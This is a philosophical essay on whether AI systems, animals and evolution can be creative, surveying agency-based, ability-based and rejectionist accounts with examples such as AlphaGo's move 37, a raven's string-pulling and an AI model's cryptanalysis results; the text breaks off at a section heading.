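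Helliwell's example of evaluation is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes images and a second scores how well they would pass for images from the training set. A system that writes several solutions, tests them and discards the failures would be a clearer example, because the second network normally runs during training and developers usually leave it out of the finished system. The second network also rewards images for resembling existing ones, which is an odd standard for originality.

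Mechanical search is harder to define than Gaut suggests. He calls Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess", because it searched through vast numbers of positions. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, also searches, but one of its networks selects promising moves and another assesses the positions they lead to, so it leaves most possibilities unsearched. Lee said that a surprising move, the 37th of one game, persuaded him that AlphaGo was creative. Helliwell doubts that Gaut can easily exclude AlphaGo but doesn't rest the case for machine creativity on that move.

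Gaut's main reason for denying that computers have flair is that they may be unable to understand anything. He takes this from John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following an instruction book, without knowing a word of the language. One common reply is that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Helliwell leaves that dispute open and argues that skill doesn't need understanding, pointing out that great athletes don't always make great coaches.

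That example shows only that someone can be skilled without being able to explain the skill. A tennis player who can't explain her serve still adjusts it when the wind changes, and we could reasonably call that practical understanding. If flair requires only this, Gaut has less reason to rely on Searle, because we can test whether a program makes similar adjustments.

Helliwell concludes that AI can have flair without being an agent, because a system can act with a purpose without beliefs or desires. Gaut could accept that such a system does much of what creative people do and still hold that creativity is an exercise of agency. He would then need one of the earlier arguments to explain why agency is necessary, because flair would no longer explain it.

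### Curiosity

Brainard adds a condition about the maker's motives. One carpenter builds an ornate dollhouse by following a plan from a library book. Another starts with a vague idea and tries things out to see what she can make. Brainard thinks only the second is creative, because she is finding something out. Gaut similarly holds that a creative person can't know precisely in advance both her goal and how to reach it. From this Brainard concludes that creativity requires curiosity, a motivation to pursue things like knowledge and understanding.

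Curiosity doesn't require great intelligence, and Brainard accepts that other animals have it. The AI models of 2023, which Brainard discusses, lack it. They pursue only what someone tells them to, and although they learn, it doesn't matter to them whether they do. Brainard also quotes ChatGPT denying that it has preferences, but this is poor evidence, since its developers trained it on how to answer.

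The dollhouse example doesn't show that curiosity is necessary. The first carpenter lacks curiosity, but she is also following someone else's plan, which is enough to explain why she isn't creative. A better test would be a songwriter who wants only to pay the rent and has no interest in learning anything, but writes an original and beautiful tune. Most people would call that songwriter creative. Brainard could say that the songwriter must have been curious about how the tune would turn out, but if wanting to know whether a line works counts as curiosity, then curiosity is hardly more than checking one's work.

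### Runco's pseudo-creativity

Mark Runco, who helped to give the standard definition its name, no longer thinks it is enough. In a review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, Runco (2025) adds authenticity, meaning honest self-expression, and intentionality, meaning making choices mindfully. He argues that AI has no self to express and produces hypotheses only when prompted, whereas people often find their own problems because something interests them. He calls AI's output artificial creativity or even "pseudo-creativity", an older term for things that look creative but come from a process with some other aim, such as fame.

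Runco has a practical reason for caring about process. If one student hands in a brilliant essay written by a chatbot and another hands in a rougher essay of her own, a teacher who wants to develop creativity should care more about the second. That is a good reason to study how people create, but it doesn't show that only people can create. Runco also denies that submarines swim, partly because a description of how a submarine moves would not help anyone teach a person to swim, but that standard may also imply that fish don't swim.

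His point about prompts depends on how much the prompt specifies. A biologist who asks a system to test a particular gene has chosen the problem for it, but if she asks only for a promising line of research, the system has to find the problem itself. People also do creative work to order, as Michelangelo did when a pope commissioned him to paint the Sistine Chapel ceiling.

Runco argues that if AI can satisfy the standard definition, the definition must be too liberal. This assumes that AI is not creative, which is the point in dispute.

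### Acceptance by a community

In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), the philosopher Sean Kelly argues that an innovation is creative only if some community eventually accepts it as good. In 1913 a riot broke out at a concert that Schoenberg was conducting in Vienna, during a song by Alban Berg. But listeners came to hear a vision of modern life in Schoenberg's own music, and it changed what people understand music to be. Kelly requires only that we can properly interpret the music that way, whether or not Schoenberg consciously aimed at it. He thinks we can't interpret a machine's music that way, because an algorithm is not a moral agent. He compares the greatness of music we know an algorithm produced to that of an *Othello* typed by a monkey.

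Requiring a community's acceptance would not by itself exclude machines. Top Go players have adopted ideas from AlphaGo, and Kelly grants that the program is creative in an important sense. But he considers Go a "toy domain" because winning settles which moves are good, whereas a great artist changes our idea of what is good. His exclusion of machines from art therefore depends on his claim about moral agency. Requiring acceptance also has the odd consequence that a poet who burned all her poems before anyone read them would not have been creative, however good they were.

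Kelly also argued that no machine could massively surpass us in mathematics. He reasoned that if we understood the machine's proof, the machine would not have left us far behind, and if we didn't, the proof would not count as one. But following a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a machine could far surpass us at finding proofs that we can understand. Kelly allowed that a machine that solved a famous open problem might count as a creative mathematician, but he compared it to AlphaGo rather than to Schoenberg. Such a machine was hypothetical when he wrote, but AI systems have since solved several famous open problems.

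### Modelling an agent and being one

An older objection to creative computers is that they only follow rules. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that rules don't prevent creativity, since artists often work within strict ones. Georges Perec, for example, wrote a novel in French without the letter *e*. Thomson-Jones argues that such work is creative only because an agent is following the rules. Generative AI produces new things and can appear to be an agent, but in Thomson-Jones's view its rules are for modelling some of the functions of agency and can't make the system an agent.

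Whether this is right depends on what agency is like. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet, but a computer model of someone doing addition does add. If agency consists in pursuing goals, choosing between options and correcting mistakes, then a system that models all of this well enough is doing it. If agency also requires something that no program could supply, such as a living body or conscious experience, Thomson-Jones is right. But that requirement needs a separate argument, because the difference between a model and the real thing doesn't establish whether agency is like a storm or like addition.

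### Whose intentions?

Defenders of the agency condition can also attribute the intentions behind a machine's work to people. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* (2021), Stokes and Paul wrote that we may readily credit the programmers of an image generator, and perhaps the users who write its prompts, but be reluctant to credit the program. Brainard quotes the poet and programmer Allison Parrish, who publishes the poems her code generates under her name alone and doesn't share credit with the program, just as Pollock didn't share credit with a paint can.

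This works well for Parrish, who writes the program and publishes the results as her own, but less well for someone who types "a sonnet about cheese" into a chatbot. Pearson and colleagues reply that neither the user nor the programmers could have foreseen the output, and some image generators rewrite the user's prompt first.

But artists often can't foresee what they will make either. Picasso reportedly said, "To know what you're going to draw, you have to begin drawing." Pearson and colleagues mention such artists when they argue that creativity doesn't need a conscious plan, so they can't consistently deny the user credit just because the sonnet surprised the user.

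A better question is who made the choices along the way. Picasso chose each line in response to the last, whereas the person who asked for the sonnet chose only the subject and the form. Someone who sends a picture back fifty times with detailed corrections has chosen much more and deserves more of the credit. When nobody has made most of the choices, a defender of the agency condition can say the result is new and valuable but not creative, like an oyster's pearl. That position is consistent, but its defender can no longer explain the result by anyone's intentions.

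### Agency without consciousness

If artists often work without a conscious plan, the agency condition can't require one. A defender can reply that Picasso at least consciously intended to draw something. But Amy Kind suggests in *Creative products and creative processes* that even this may be too much to require. If some human creativity comes from the subconscious, creative work may not need consciousness at all.

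Several philosophers separate intention from consciousness. Daniel Dennett argued that we attribute intentions to people because it helps us predict what they will do, and that we may attribute them to computers for the same reason. Helliwell's *Creativity, Agency, and AI* disputes that considerations of agency straightforwardly show that AI can't be creative.

The philosopher Tom McClelland doubts that this will persuade anyone. According to Pearson and colleagues, he argues that a defender of machine creativity can easily say that agency doesn't require consciousness, but an opponent can just as easily say that it does. He calls the outcome a "dialectical stalemate".

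Even if creativity requires consciousness, it doesn't follow that AI isn't creative. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness*, argues that solid evidence on whether an AI could be conscious is hard to get, so the only justifiable position is agnosticism. Anyone who accepts this and thinks that creativity requires consciousness should conclude that we don't know whether AI can be creative, but Kelly and Runco both say that it can't.

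### What we could test

Some of these conditions concern behaviour, so we could test them in an animal or a program. We can test for purpose by blocking the usual way to a result and seeing whether the animal or program looks for another. We can test for judgement by supplying a rule that gives a bad result in an unusual case and seeing whether the animal or program departs from it. We can test whether a chimpanzee evaluates its paintings by letting it decide when to stop. Helliwell cites reports of chimpanzees that wanted to complete unfinished pictures and refused to add to finished ones. We can ask a program to pick the best of ten of its drafts and compare its choice with that of judges who don't know which it picked.

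Brainard borrows a test for curiosity from the philosopher Lani Watson, who says we shouldn't usually call someone curious about a subject if they turn down free information about it. We could offer an animal or a program the same choice, provided nobody had told or trained it to accept. We can also observe whether a community takes up a machine's ideas. Its members should not know where the ideas came from, because their attitudes to machines could affect their response.

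Other conditions can't be tested yet, such as whether learning matters to a program, whether a poem honestly expresses a self, or whether a crow consciously wants the food it is working for. Better behavioural tests would not settle Thomson-Jones's question, because a good enough model of an agent would behave like one. With other people, we rely on what they tell us and on how similar they are to us. A crow can't tell us what it wants, but it has a brain and shares a distant ancestor with us. A chatbot can describe wishes at length, but it learned to do so from people describing theirs, so its descriptions may not be evidence that it has any.

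## The view that creativity is an ability any system could have

Several philosophers have looked for a condition that excludes Gaut's spilled paint without mentioning intention, so that no one has to test for conscious wants. They all require the good result to depend on how the system works, rather than just on luck.

### Evolution without a designer

In *Creativity Without Agency*, Currie and Turner argue that evolution is creative. Their main example is the ceratopsids, the horned dinosaurs that included *Triceratops*. Their skulls shared a basic plan: a horn on the nose, sometimes two more on the brow, and a frill at the back. From this plan, a wide variety of horns and frills evolved.

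Currie and Turner find each of Boden's three kinds of creativity in evolution. Sexual reproduction combines the genes of two parents. Mutation and selection move a population through a range of possible bodies, which resembles exploring a conceptual space. Occasionally a change opens up a new range, as when multicellular organisms evolved and could grow much larger than single cells.

Evolution differs from spilling paint over and over again because selection isn't random, even though mutation largely is. Variants that suit their surroundings leave more descendants. Currie and Turner call this sensitivity to context and include it in "evolutionary flair", a version of Gaut's flair that leaves out goals and understanding. The other parts are Boden's three processes, spontaneity, and a tendency to make us ask how the result came about.

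Evolution is sensitive to its circumstances in a weaker sense than an agent is. If a key won't turn, a locksmith notices and tries something else. If a drought kills the plants with shallow roots, the next generation has deeper roots, but no plant noticed a problem or tried a solution. In both cases the result suits the new conditions, which isn't true when someone knocks over a pot of paint. The locksmith can also take the lock apart because she expects this to help later, whereas selection can't favour a trait for its usefulness a thousand generations from now. She also has a goal that she can fail to reach. Pearson and colleagues describe evolution as overcoming hurdles, but a hurdle is an obstacle only to something trying to get past it.

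Currie and Turner reply that goals and understanding are just how people manage to be creative. They adapt this argument from Gaut, who says the same about imagination. The comparison shows only that creativity might not need goals. Currie and Turner would also accept two concepts of creativity, one with intention and one without, and they think even this would be a major concession from their opponents.

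### Tuning

In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Peter Langland-Hassan uses songwriting as an example of work that is neither carefully planned nor a fluke. Neil Young has said that he stops writing as soon as he starts thinking, and starts again when an idea comes from nowhere. Paul Simon consciously tries not to think about what a song should say.

Langland-Hassan compares such songwriters to a guitar tuned to an open chord. The strings sound good together because of the tuning, even if the person strumming has no chord in mind. Young's genes and experiences have tuned him in a similar way, and training tunes a neural network. Nobody gives the network explicit rules. It starts with random connection strengths, which an algorithm adjusts after each error, over thousands or millions of trials, until the network responds well even to new examples.

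Langland-Hassan thinks the lack of explicit rules matters because someone who writes out instructions must already have all the interesting results in mind. But Deep Blue's programmers wrote explicit instructions for searching through chess positions without foreseeing the moves that beat Kasparov. A hand-written program could therefore be tuned too.

A more serious problem, which Pearson and colleagues point out, is that a tuned system might turn out one formulaic work after another, just as a guitar in open tuning plays the same chord every time. They also object that a single good output could be a fluke. If you heard one pleasant chord from the next room, you couldn't tell whether somebody had tuned the guitar or the strings happened to be at those pitches.

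### Creative ability

Pearson and colleagues define creativity as an ability. They consider a system creative if its internal organisation has led it to produce at least one new and valuable thing, and if it could, other things being equal, do so again in a way that isn't random. The word "could" matters because people keep abilities they aren't using, as a pianist does while asleep.

They prefer "ability" to "skill" because Gaut and Helliwell take a skill to be something learned, and it shouldn't matter how a system came to be creative. They reject "virtue" because the designer of a torture device can be creative. If a black box repeatedly produced masterpieces, they would call it creative even if it could tell us nothing about its intentions.

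We usually can't observe the relevant organisation directly, so we have to infer it. Pearson and colleagues list six kinds of evidence for it. None is necessary, and different kinds can together make a convincing case. The examples of a human inventor, a raven and an AI model illustrate how this evidence can be used.

In 1941, the Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral noticed how burrs clung to his trousers and his dog's fur. He spent about eight years developing an artificial version, Velcro. Marta Halina's *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021) describes a raven that had to reach food hanging from its perch on a long string. After a few pecks, the raven pulled up some string, stepped on the slack, and repeated this until it had the food.

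Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also used it to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Paganini's *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (2026) reports that the model worked "mostly autonomously" and that the AES attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks.

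| Evidence | De Mestral | The raven | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated performance | One famous invention, reached through many smaller steps | Repeated its method without error | Two new attacks on different targets |
| Controlled unpredictability | Took an idea for a fastener from a plant | Found an unusual method without apparent trial and error | Its choice of words varies but isn't purely random |
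| Perceived intention | Set out to imitate the burr | Seemed to be after the food | Worked towards a goal that researchers had set |
| Design | Nobody designed him to invent | Nobody designed it, though evolution shaped it | Engineers built it to solve problems |
| Responsiveness to obstacles | Replaced cotton, which wore out, with nylon | Held the slack when one pull wasn't enough | Continued when researchers rejected easier aims |
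| Explaining afterwards | Could say what gave him the idea | Can't explain | Produced results that experts could check |

Repeated performance is good evidence of creativity only if the problems differ. Once the raven had pulled up the first length of string, repeating the action five times showed control but no further originality. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, provides better evidence for AI. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones. The benchmark tested an updated version, Mythos 5, rather than Mythos Preview. A model can also break a scheme by a known method, but results like these are hard to attribute to luck.

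Unpredictability is weaker evidence of creativity. Pearson and colleagues want a creative system to avoid both mechanical repetition and pure chance, and they note that language models often choose less likely words. They add that human input continually changes many models' parameters, but most deployed models' parameters stay fixed between updates. In any case, a model that always gave the same answer to the same question could still be creative if it found good new answers to new questions.

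The evidence about intention is mixed in Claude's case. Willison (2026) reproduces some of the researchers' prompts in a blog post about the results, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. In one, the researchers complain that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" and so don't try. In another, they refuse to change the targets. The researchers evidently supplied the ambition and much of the persistence, but these prompts don't contain the attacks. The researchers' contribution matters less on the ability view than on the agency view, because a system can work towards a goal that somebody else chose.

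If engineers built a system to produce new and valuable things, we have some reason to expect more of them from it. But evidence of design can also count against creativity. Halina notes that psychologists who study animals try to rule out behaviour that evolution has built in. Betty, a crow that bent a wire into a hook, seemed less inventive after biologists found that her species naturally makes hooked tools. Design counts against creativity when it supplies the solution to the problem at hand, but a built-in ability to solve unfamiliar problems still supports it.

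A creator's explanation of how it made something can be wrong. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written, its answer described choosing an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymed AABB. People misdescribe how they work too, and many songwriters say they have no idea where their songs come from. Asking why a result works is more useful because other people can check the answer, though checking can be slow. The Hacker News reports that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that one of Claude's results was correct.

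### AlphaGo and the range of an ability

Halina applies the standards of animal psychology to AlphaGo. Psychologists who study insight in animals look for two capacities in particular. One is planning, in which the animal tries out actions in its head before acting. The other is a general understanding of how things work, which lets it use an object in a way it hasn't seen before.

AlphaGo has something like the capacity to plan. One neural network, trained on 28.4 million positions and moves from human games and then on games against itself, suggests promising moves. The program simulates how play might continue after each one, judges the resulting positions using a second network and quick simulated games, and uses the results to update its estimates of the earlier moves. It also favours moves it has rarely tried, so the search extends beyond those the first network rates highly. It then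 plays the move it has simulated most often. Halina compares this to mental planning because AlphaGo can consider a move and reject it without playing it.

This helps explain move 37. Go players traditionally place stones on the third line from the edge to gain territory and on the fourth to gain influence, but AlphaGo played on the fifth. The position looked "ridiculous" at first, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI's Language Problem* (2016). AlphaGo often plays unconventional moves successfully, such as leaving a local exchange before experts would consider it finished. Its search method explains why these moves tend to work, so the success of move 37 was probably not just luck.

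AlphaGo lacks general understanding, however. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, and a person who knows ordinary Go can usually adapt to this rule. AlphaGo can't, because its training and input are specific to the standard game. Halina concludes that AlphaGo doesn't solve problems the way animals do, but does not conclude that it is uncreative.

Halina credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity because it changed how people think about Go. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* argues that agents built on language models can't yet achieve this, since even the new tools they make come from a model of existing human language. AlphaGo isn't a language model, so both claims could be true. The judgment also depends on whose thinking changed. AlphaGo overturned ideas that Go players held, but its successor AlphaGo Zero, which beat it 100–0, learned without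 human games and so didn't start with those ideas.

Creative abilities can be narrow. Being unable to design a bridge wouldn't have made Schoenberg a less creative composer. But if a small change to the rules of Go stops a program such as AlphaGo from playing at all, its ability is unusually narrow. Describing the range of a system's ability is therefore more informative than saying only whether the system is creative. Current general-purpose AI models work in many fields, so AlphaGo's narrowness is not a limit on AI in general.

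### Goals of its own

On the ability view, a system can be creative even if its goals come from someone else. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, think many people would find this unsatisfactory. They imagine an interview in which The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits, has to answer truthfully. None of its answers gives a goal of its own. It says it painted a portrait in a certain way because a newspaper article had set its simulated mood, and it read the article because its programmer told it to. The programmer, it explains, wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would seem more creative.

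Guckelsberger and colleagues use living things as an example of systems with goals of their own. A rock continues to exist without doing anything, but a bacterium has to keep acting to stay alive, so some things are good or bad for it regardless of what anyone else wants. In their minimal model, an intentional agent must generate and maintain itself as a distinct thing. It must also, in effect, notice when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and act to move away from them. Such an agent shows "adaptive creativity" when it responds to a disturbance in a way that is new to it and lets it continue to exist.

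The model does not refer to consciousness or human judges. It also explains how people might overlook creativity in a creature with a very different body, because they may not see what is valuable to that creature. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this the embodiment distance.

But the model sets a low bar for novelty, because any useful response to an unfamiliar disturbance can count. A bacterium that swims away from a new poison, just as it does from every other poison, would qualify. Ingenuity, as defined earlier, also requires that the system's existing methods have failed.

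A creative system may also not need goals of its own. Anthropic's researchers chose HAWK as a target, but that doesn't make an attack on it less inventive. People also create things that don't help them survive, and sometimes ruin their health doing so. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that a large gap remains between their minimal agents and human artists. They also regard creativity as an essentially contested concept, and present their model as a way to widen what could count as creative, not as the only correct account.

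### One masterpiece

A definition of creativity that depends on doing something again seems unfair to Emily Brontë, who wrote only one novel. Pearson and colleagues point to the many choices that went into *Wuthering Heights*, the obstacles Brontë overcame while writing it, and documents from her life that show she planned it. This is good evidence that she could have written another.

The same reasoning should apply to machines. Pearson and colleagues say we wouldn't call a machine creative if it made one painting and then broke down. But if it broke down because a fuse blew, it may have been able to paint more, just as Brontë may have been able to write more when she died. We have less evidence about the machine, but that doesn't show it lacked the ability.

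Very quick achievements are harder to judge. Lee's only win against AlphaGo came in the fourth game, thanks to move 78, which the London Review of Books (2016) describes as "a moment of apparently inexplicable intuition". Lee had won 18 world titles, so we have plenty of other evidence of his ability. If a beginner played the same move and never played another good one, we would probably call it luck, unless the beginner could explain why it worked.

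The ability view has trouble with someone who has one real insight, can explain it, and could never have had another. Its defenders could deny that she was creative, which seems harsh. Or they could say that she had the ability only for that moment, but then "ability" means little more than that the insight wasn't an accident. Langland-Hassan's tuning handles this case better because it doesn't require her to be able to do anything similar again.

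### Does it admit too much?

Gaut objects that without a requirement of agency, an oyster that makes a new pearl would count as creative. Oysters make pearls repeatedly, their bodies are organised to do it, and no two pearls are exactly alike. Pearson and colleagues could exclude the oyster by saying that another pearl isn't new in any interesting sense. They don't want to exclude evolution, and this reply wouldn't exclude it, because its products differ enormously.

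Pearson and colleagues' definition of creativity is unclear because it requires a system to produce things in a "goal-directed (i.e., non-random)" way, but a process can be non-random without being goal-directed. A river doesn't carve its valley at random, but it has no goal. Pearson and colleagues call evolution blind because it has no goal in place before it starts. Evolution therefore isn't creative if creativity requires a goal, but if creativity requires only non-randomness, the condition excludes very little.

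Currie and Turner also offer a more permissive account, on which a process is creative if its products reward aesthetic attention and learning about the process deepens that attention. This could include the volcanic forces that shaped a beautiful landscape, and perhaps whatever formed a mud puddle. They reply that people don't usually give puddles this kind of attention, that being permissive may be right, or that we could restrict the account to processes with flair. They also give up trying to exclude luck, accepting that a person who thrashes about in a dark room full of paint and happens to make a brilliant picture has gone through a creative process, although he deserves no praise for it.

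When comparing the creativity of people, animals and machines, it makes sense to require that a system have a goal, meaning only that it works towards some outcome and can fail to reach it. This requirement includes the raven and Claude but excludes rivers and evolution. Biologists would lose little, since they can describe how evolution produces new forms without calling it creative.

### Does usage settle it?

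Pearson and colleagues also defend their view on the grounds that a theory of creativity should, they think, broadly fit the way experts and other people use the word. They criticise theorists who simply declare much of that usage wrong. They intend their two studies of the phrase "creative AI" to show that writers increasingly call AI creative.

For the news study, Pearson and colleagues searched 23.5 billion words from online newspapers and magazines and, as in the book study, found a recent rise. They searched in March 2026, and the news collection continues to the present, but they plotted the results only up to 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the charts leave out almost all of the period in which chatbots have been popular. The news chart also shows total counts, which can rise simply because the collection contains more articles. Comparing "creative AI" with "creative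 painter" and similar phrases partly corrects for this.

Pearson and colleagues reply that their hypothesis survives even if some writers used the phrase in denials or without much thought. That is true, but a better test would be to read a random sample of the sentences and record whether each writer was calling AI creative.

Even a good study of usage couldn't settle whether AI is creative, because people can be wrong about what a word applies to, as Hitchcock's passer-by was with the sub-station. Pearson and colleagues also note that marketing hype may influence how people talk about AI. A better argument for the ability view is that it explains why a painter is creative and the person who knocked over the paint isn't. This explanation doesn't depend on whether people call AI creative.

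## The view that science should stop using the word

The philosopher Henry Shevlin argued in 2020 that comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, might do better to stop asking whether animals are creative. He thinks creativity may be more like wit, charisma or good taste than like memory or learning. People talk sensibly about charisma even though researchers don't run experiments to test animals for it.

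### Shevlin's case

Part of the problem is that theorists disagree about what they are studying. They propose different third conditions for creativity, besides novelty and value, and some don't even accept that creative things must be valuable. The psychologist Robert Weisberg counts anything new that someone makes intentionally as creative, whether or not anyone ever values it. Memory researchers also have rival theories, but they agree roughly on what memory is and on some tasks that test it. People who disagree about human creativity can at least point to shared examples, such as Picasso, but there are no shared examples of animal creativity because some researchers deny that any animal is creative.

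Even the standard definition is hard to apply to animals. Whether an act is new depends on how finely we divide up behaviour, and Shevlin knows of no principled way to do that. Value is also hard to judge, because most animals probably can't evaluate their own work. A biologist might instead call an act valuable if it helps the animal survive or breed. Shevlin objects to this with the example of keas, which are very curious New Zealand parrots. Their curiosity was fairly safe when they had few predators. It may be getting them killed now that people have introduced weasels and cats, but they are no less creative than before.

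The kea example is a good objection to measuring value by survival. It is a weaker objection to judging an act by whether it got the animal what it wanted, since a kea that opens a box gets the food inside, whatever later happens to the species. But that test doesn't cover play or exploration, where the animal may not want anything in particular.

Shevlin's last complaint is that researchers have no agreed measure of creativity, even in people. In one common test, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, and in another, they look for a word that links three others. Such tests may measure abilities that help people be creative rather than creativity itself. Shevlin cites a 2010 review of 45 brain-imaging studies, which found little overlap between the brain areas that different creativity tasks activated.

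Newer evidence is more encouraging. *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease* (Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) combined 36 imaging studies in which 857 people did tasks involving music, writing, drawing or divergent thinking. The active spots again varied widely, but 86% of the studies reported spots within a single circuit of regions whose activity tends to fall when activity rises in the right frontal pole, at the front of the brain. Random spots and spots from memory tasks didn't fit the circuit as well.

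Shevlin says a clear basis in the brain would count against his view, and this result is a step towards one. However, the circuit may reflect something else the tasks share, such as relaxing self-criticism. The result is also little help with crows, whose brains are organised differently, and no help with programs.

Measures of machine creativity are no more settled. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several automatic scores for 100 human stories and 100 machine stories with ratings by people and by language models, and finds that the automatic scores have serious limitations. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, say the field still lacks a formal definition that works across art, science and games. They propose one based on Boden's three criteria and report that it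 works for chess moves and paintings.

### Too early, or the wrong concept?

Shevlin distinguishes two versions of his proposal. In weak rejectionism, scientists can't yet study creativity across species but may be able to one day. In strong rejectionism, creativity is the wrong concept for this research because it depends too much on everyday language and on values that vary between cultures. Shevlin favours the strong version but doesn't claim to have proved it.

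He also says he does not believe that humans are special. He thinks many animals probably have most of the abilities we associate with creativity in people. His proposal is for comparative psychology. He suggests in a footnote that AI researchers might follow it too, but he takes no position on whether psychologists who study people should.

Most of his evidence supports the weak version at least as well as the strong one. We would expect competing definitions and poor tests if the concept were hopeless, but also if the research were young. The concept's dependence on values is a better argument for the strong version, convincing for art but less so for ingenuity, where success is easier to observe.

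### What to measure instead

Shevlin proposes that scientists study narrower things, such as innovation, behavioural flexibility, exploration, attraction to novelty and learning. In *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024) measured several of these, or closely related ones, in 203 birds from 15 species.

| Capacity | Measure |
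|---|---|
| Problem-solving | How many trials a bird needs to get past four obstacles to food, by pulling, flipping, piercing or dragging |
| Self-control | Whether it goes to the open end of a transparent tube instead of pecking at the food through the wall |
| Associative learning | How many trials it needs to learn which of two colours signals food |
| Reversal learning, a common test of flexibility | How many trials it needs after the colours swap roles |
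| Fear of novelty | How long it takes to feed beside a strange object |
| Innovation in the wild | How many new behaviours observers have reported in the species, adjusted for how much research it attracts |

A bird may feed beside a strange object because the object doesn't interest it, so a lack of fear of novelty doesn't show attraction to it. A better test of attraction would be to offer the object without food and see whether the bird approaches.

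Species that did better on the obstacles had invented more feeding techniques in the wild and had larger brains. Self-control and the two kinds of learning predicted neither. When Audet and colleagues compared the four laboratory skills across species, only the two kinds of learning were correlated. They had expected some of the skills to diverge, because persistence helps a bird remove an obstacle but hinders it when it should give up on a colour that is no longer rewarded.

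"Behavioural flexibility" therefore has some of the same problems as "creativity". *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* concedes that critics have some justification for calling it ill-defined. Findings also differ between species. *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts* cites earlier work in which flexibility affected how well grackles innovated on a box with several ways in. But in *Innovation, Inhibition and Flexibility in Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, measures of flexibility didn't predict whether monkeys would go on innovating on later days.

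Shevlin could reasonably take the bird study as support. Its experiments showed that flexibility isn't a single thing, and biologists can now report the separate scores without arguing over which is real flexibility. But the study also relied on a broad idea, innovation in the wild, to show which laboratory test was most useful. Its measure of innovation depends on what human observers thought was new enough to report.

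### Does the dispute go away?

Shevlin expects the objection that he is only moving the problem elsewhere. He replies that if a scientist says a crow meets her definition of creativity, people will ask whether it is *really* creative, but that they have no similar question to ask if she says only that the crow scored well on a certain test of flexibility.

Whether science should stop using the word "creativity" depends on what word would replace it. Shevlin is happy for scientists to keep studying insight in animals, but Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, argues that "insight" also means different things in different fields. Psychologists who study people rely heavily on reports of an "aha" feeling. Animals can't report one, so researchers who study them look for sudden solutions that trial and error can't explain. Shupe suggests describing the animal research in terms of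 means-end reasoning instead.

Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, describes a way to find out how much of a dispute is about a word, which is to ban the word and see whether the two sides still disagree. If we ban "creative" from the debate about evolution, little disagreement remains, because both sides accept the same account of mutation and selection. Much remains in the debate about chatbots, where Gaut and his critics would still disagree about whether a program can understand anything, and Thomson-Jones would still deny that a program becomes an agent by modelling one.

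AlphaGo falls in between. Everyone can agree that it searches through possible moves and can't adapt to Tibetan Go. They may still disagree about whether its search is a kind of mental simulation, since simulation in people relies on the hippocampus, a brain region AlphaGo lacks. Boyle doubts that studying mechanisms instead of broad capacities will end such disputes, because it can be just as hard to agree on whether two minds share a mechanism. Boyle recommends asking what the classification is for. A doctor studying empathy disorders, for example, has reason to care whether a rat's brain produces empathy as ours does, while a biologist studying how empathy evolved may care more about shared ancestry.

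Scientists could also keep the word and define it in each study. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) describes a framework called SPECS, in which researchers define creativity for the system they are studying and then derive tests from that definition. This makes each study clearer, but a crow and a program that pass tests based on different definitions haven't shown the same ability.

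### Likeness to Shakespeare

In *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* (2018), Melvin Chen proposes that we judge creativity by likeness to typical examples, or prototypes, rather than by a list of conditions. Many people in Western countries think of a robin as a typical bird, while people in Southeast Asia may think of a chicken. For creativity, the prototype might be Shakespeare. A child who works out how to fix a tricycle bell would be somewhat like him, and a monkey hitting typewriter keys would be hardly like him.

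To find the prototypes, Chen would ask ordinary people to name examples of different kinds of creativity and list their features. Researchers would give each feature a weight, based on how often people mentioned it. The likeness of a new case to the prototype would then be

s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is 1 if the new case has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the feature's weight. A case counts as creative if s is high enough. Prototypes can change over time, which helps to explain why van Gogh died poor and is now famous, while Ernest Meissonier, whose paintings won prizes in the same period, is largely forgotten.

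This is a plausible account of how people use the word, but it makes the human standard hard to avoid. Suppose people describe Shakespeare as original (weight 0.4), skilled (0.3) and drawing on his experience of life (0.3), and the threshold for counting as creative is 0.6. A program with the first two features scores 0.7 and counts as creative. If people care more about experience, so that the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the same program scores 0.5 and doesn't count. A crow or a program could become a prototype, but only once enough people already thought of it as creative.

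Chen admits that it isn't clear how people pick prototypes or decide borderline cases without some criteria, and that creativity may turn out to be several different things. Shevlin likes the proposal as an account of the everyday concept, but because that concept varies with culture and context, he would keep it out of comparative psychology.

### Leaving it to human judges

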